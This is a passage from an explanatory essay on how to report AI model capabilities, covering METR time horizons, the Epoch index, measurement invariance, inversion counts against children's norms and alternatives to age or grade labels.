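If a model followed that order strictly, it would complete every task up to some length and fail every longer one, so its 50% and 80% horizons would be nearly the same. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

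METR fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 5$, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would mean an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 39 minutes. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a $\beta$ of only about 0.58. At that value, doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by a third, and the model would still fail about 9% of tasks that take a person five minutes.

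We can express this as an inversion rate. Suppose the model attempts a 27-minute task and a task of 4 hours 49 minutes, and completes exactly one. If the two results are independent, the completed task is the longer one in a fifth of such cases. A tenfold difference in human working time therefore corresponds to a difference in difficulty of only about 1.4 logits for the model.

Several things could widen the gap between the two horizons without the model having an unusual order of abilities:

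- Long tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, however small that chance was. For Claude Opus 4.5 this would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, so it explains part of the gap but not all of it.
- Working time is an imperfect measure of human difficulty. Renaming a thousand files by hand takes hours but requires little skill, while a five-minute puzzle may defeat most people. Estimates based on a few people's times can also put tasks in the wrong order.
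- A faulty task or marking program can make a short task impossible to pass. A few of these would lower success on short tasks and flatten the whole curve.
- The tasks may belong to different fields. Suppose a model completes every task of up to ten hours in one field and every task of up to 20 minutes in another. If the fields have equal numbers of tasks, its overall success rate is 100% up to 20 minutes, 50% from there to ten hours and zero beyond. A smooth curve fitted to this would have two widely separated horizons, although the model follows the order perfectly within each field.

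The last case would rule out a single label for both fields but allow a separate label for each. A tester would need the model's results on each task to tell this case apart from disorder within a field. It would also help to know the same two horizons for individual people, who don't complete every short task either.

The horizon and the Epoch index rank models in much the same order. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon. But this agreement is again about order, and a horizon of nearly five hours does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in under five hours, as the 80% figure illustrates.

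### The case against all human tests

Some researchers would go further and stop giving models human tests. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving a model such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it was dead. They argue that test makers calibrate intelligence and personality tests on a defined group of people, so a score from outside that group may measure something different or nothing at all.

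Their main technical requirement is measurement invariance. If $X$ is a set of answers, $\xi$ the trait that the test is meant to measure and $g$ the group that a test taker belongs to, then

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the answers. In words, once we know someone's level on the trait, knowing their group should not help us predict their answers. If it does help, then either the test is flawed or the trait is different in the two groups.

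A model's average score on a personality test can look human even when its answers contain no information about personality. People's average scores on a five-point scale are often near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one large sample. The tests also include reversed items, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet" for the same trait. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores high on some and low on their opposites, so its average is near the middle too.

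Counting a model's inversions against children's order is a simple way to look for the same kind of failure in an ability test. If invariance held, a model would have the same chance of passing each item as children of equal ability, so it would produce about as many inversions as they do. Far more inversions would be evidence that invariance has failed, at least for that model. A model with a normal number has passed one check of invariance, but it could still fail on items that the test leaves out.

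Sühr and colleagues are therefore right that a model's score on a human test needs checking before it is used to claim that the model has a human trait. Researchers can still use human tests and report the results simply as test scores. "GPT-5 answered 94.6% of 667 medical licensing items correctly" is true whether or not the model has anything like a doctor's understanding, and the score can be compared with other models' scores on the same items. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings of models are useful and that comparisons with people can offer insight into what models can do. Tests with human norms are also the only way to discover that a model fails items that nearly all six-year-olds pass.

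Even plain scores need to be read with care. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests with new pictures, the models' ranking stayed much the same, but their accuracies changed considerably. A score should therefore come with the name and version of the test, and a difference of a few points between a model's score and a human average on different test items means little.

They also worry that readers will draw the stronger conclusion anyway. They mention a model's widely publicized bar exam result, and three lawyers whom a court in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. They don't show that the lawyers trusted the system because of exam results, but "passed the bar exam" could plausibly encourage such a mistake. A plain score reduces this risk if it comes with an example of what the model got wrong.

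### A decision table

The tester can now decide how much to claim. It is best to check for saturation first, because a model that passes nearly every item has too few failures for an inversion count to be meaningful. The tester can then compare the model's results across subjects or abilities, and finally count inversions within each subject.

| Result of the check | What may be said | Sample statement |
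|---|---|---|
| Few inversions, and the items are not saturated | An age or grade label limited to that subject | "In arithmetic, the model performs like a typical eight-year-old." |
| The total matches, but there are many inversions | The weak reading only: a matching total | "The model passes as many of these items as a typical eight-year-old, but fails some that nearly all eight-year-olds pass." |
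| The items are saturated, or the model has an inverted profile | No label | "The model passed 97% of the algebra items and 45% of the counting items." |

"Few" should mean few compared with the children in the norm group. One reasonable rule is that the model's share of possible inversions must fall within the range that covers 95% of the children with about the same total. The model should also pass the items that nearly all of those children pass. Without item-by-item results, a matching total supports only the statement in the second row, not the one in the first.

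A label from the first row should name the test, the norm group and any tools the model had. It applies only to the subject tested. A model with a jagged profile may deserve one grade in arithmetic and another in reading, and an average of the two would not describe its performance in either subject. If the profile is inverted, any overall age is misleading.

We can apply the table to the model that took the ten-item test. It passed six items, and suppose that the typical eight-year-old also passes six. The items are not saturated, because the model failed four, but it had far more inversions than a test taker who follows the children's order would produce by chance. The second row applies, so the tester may say:

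"The model passed 6 of these 10 items, the same number as a typical eight-year-old. It failed the easiest item on the test, so it should not be relied on for tasks that an eight-year-old can do."

The third row might apply instead if a longer test gave the same result, because the model would then clearly do better on items that children find hard. With only ten items, random passes could produce the same pattern. The description "performs like a typical eight-year-old in this subject" is acceptable for the child with the same total, who had only one inversion.

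Real systems are harder to place because published results are rarely complete. ConceptNet's verbal IQ of 100 against the norms for four-year-olds supports only the claim that its total score matched the average four-year-old's, since its subtest scores were uneven and nobody published its answers item by item. GPT-5 belongs in the third row because it came close to a perfect score on the medical licensing items but did much worse than three young children on visual puzzles. Calling it "PhD-level" leaves out the puzzle result.

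### Substitutes for an age or grade

When the table allows no label, or a reader needs more than a matching total, writers can describe a model in several other ways, which rest on different assumptions about the order of difficulty.

One option is to report a separate score for each ability. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version of this in October 2025, with ten broad abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. A low score for memory then stays visible next to a high one for mathematics. The abilities don't have to be put in any order, so this format suits models with inverted profiles. However, the proposal also combines the ten scores into one percentage. Quoting only that percentage brings back Binet's problem, in which success at one thing makes up for failure at another.

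Another approach rates the tasks. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed ADeLe, a set of scales for how much of each ability a task demands. A task might require little knowledge but a lot of careful reasoning. The tester then measures how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, and can summarize each ability as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, they developed the scales because average benchmark scores don't explain or predict success on a particular new task, and relying on them means assuming that a model will meet the same conditions in use as in the test.

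Demand scales still assume an order, but only along one demand at a time, and the tester can check that order. If a model does no worse on tasks rated 4 for reasoning than on tasks rated 2, the scale doesn't work for that model. The ratings also reflect what people find demanding, so a scale could miss something that makes a task hard only for machines, such as very small details in a picture.

A scale calibrated on models, such as the Epoch index, is convenient for ranking models and following progress over several years. It assumes that benchmarks have largely the same order of difficulty for all the models, and it does not include people. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialized model may receive a low value despite being very capable in its own field. METR's horizon relates models to people by measuring task length as the time people need, but a single horizon does not show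 how gradually success declines as tasks get longer.

| Form | Assumption about order | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by ability | None between abilities | Needs a good test for every ability and gives no single figure |
| Task demands | Success falls as a rated demand rises | Someone has to rate every task on every scale |
| Index calibrated on models | Models share one order of benchmarks | Needs results from many models and has no human meaning |
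| Time horizon | Tasks that take people longer are harder for the model | Skilled people have to complete long tasks under timed conditions |

A statement in each form might read as follows. The figures for the demand scale are invented, and the others describe real models.

- **Scores by ability:** "GPT 5.3 made no mistakes on the LEVANTE math items in the item-by-item comparison, and scored about as well as guessing on mental rotation."
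- **Task demands:** "The model completes 90% of tasks rated 2 for quantitative reasoning and 50% of tasks rated 4, when the other demands are low."
- **Index calibrated on models:** "Claude Fable 5 has a value of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range of 158 to 169. GPT-5 has a value of 150."
- **Time horizon:** "On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% success rate at a length of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% success rate at 27 minutes."

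The index values come from a table of models that Epoch AI published in 2026. The difference of 11 points means that on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, where GPT-5 should score 50%, Claude Fable 5 should score about 71% if the benchmark has WeirdML's gentle slope and about 91% if it has ARC-AGI's steeper one.
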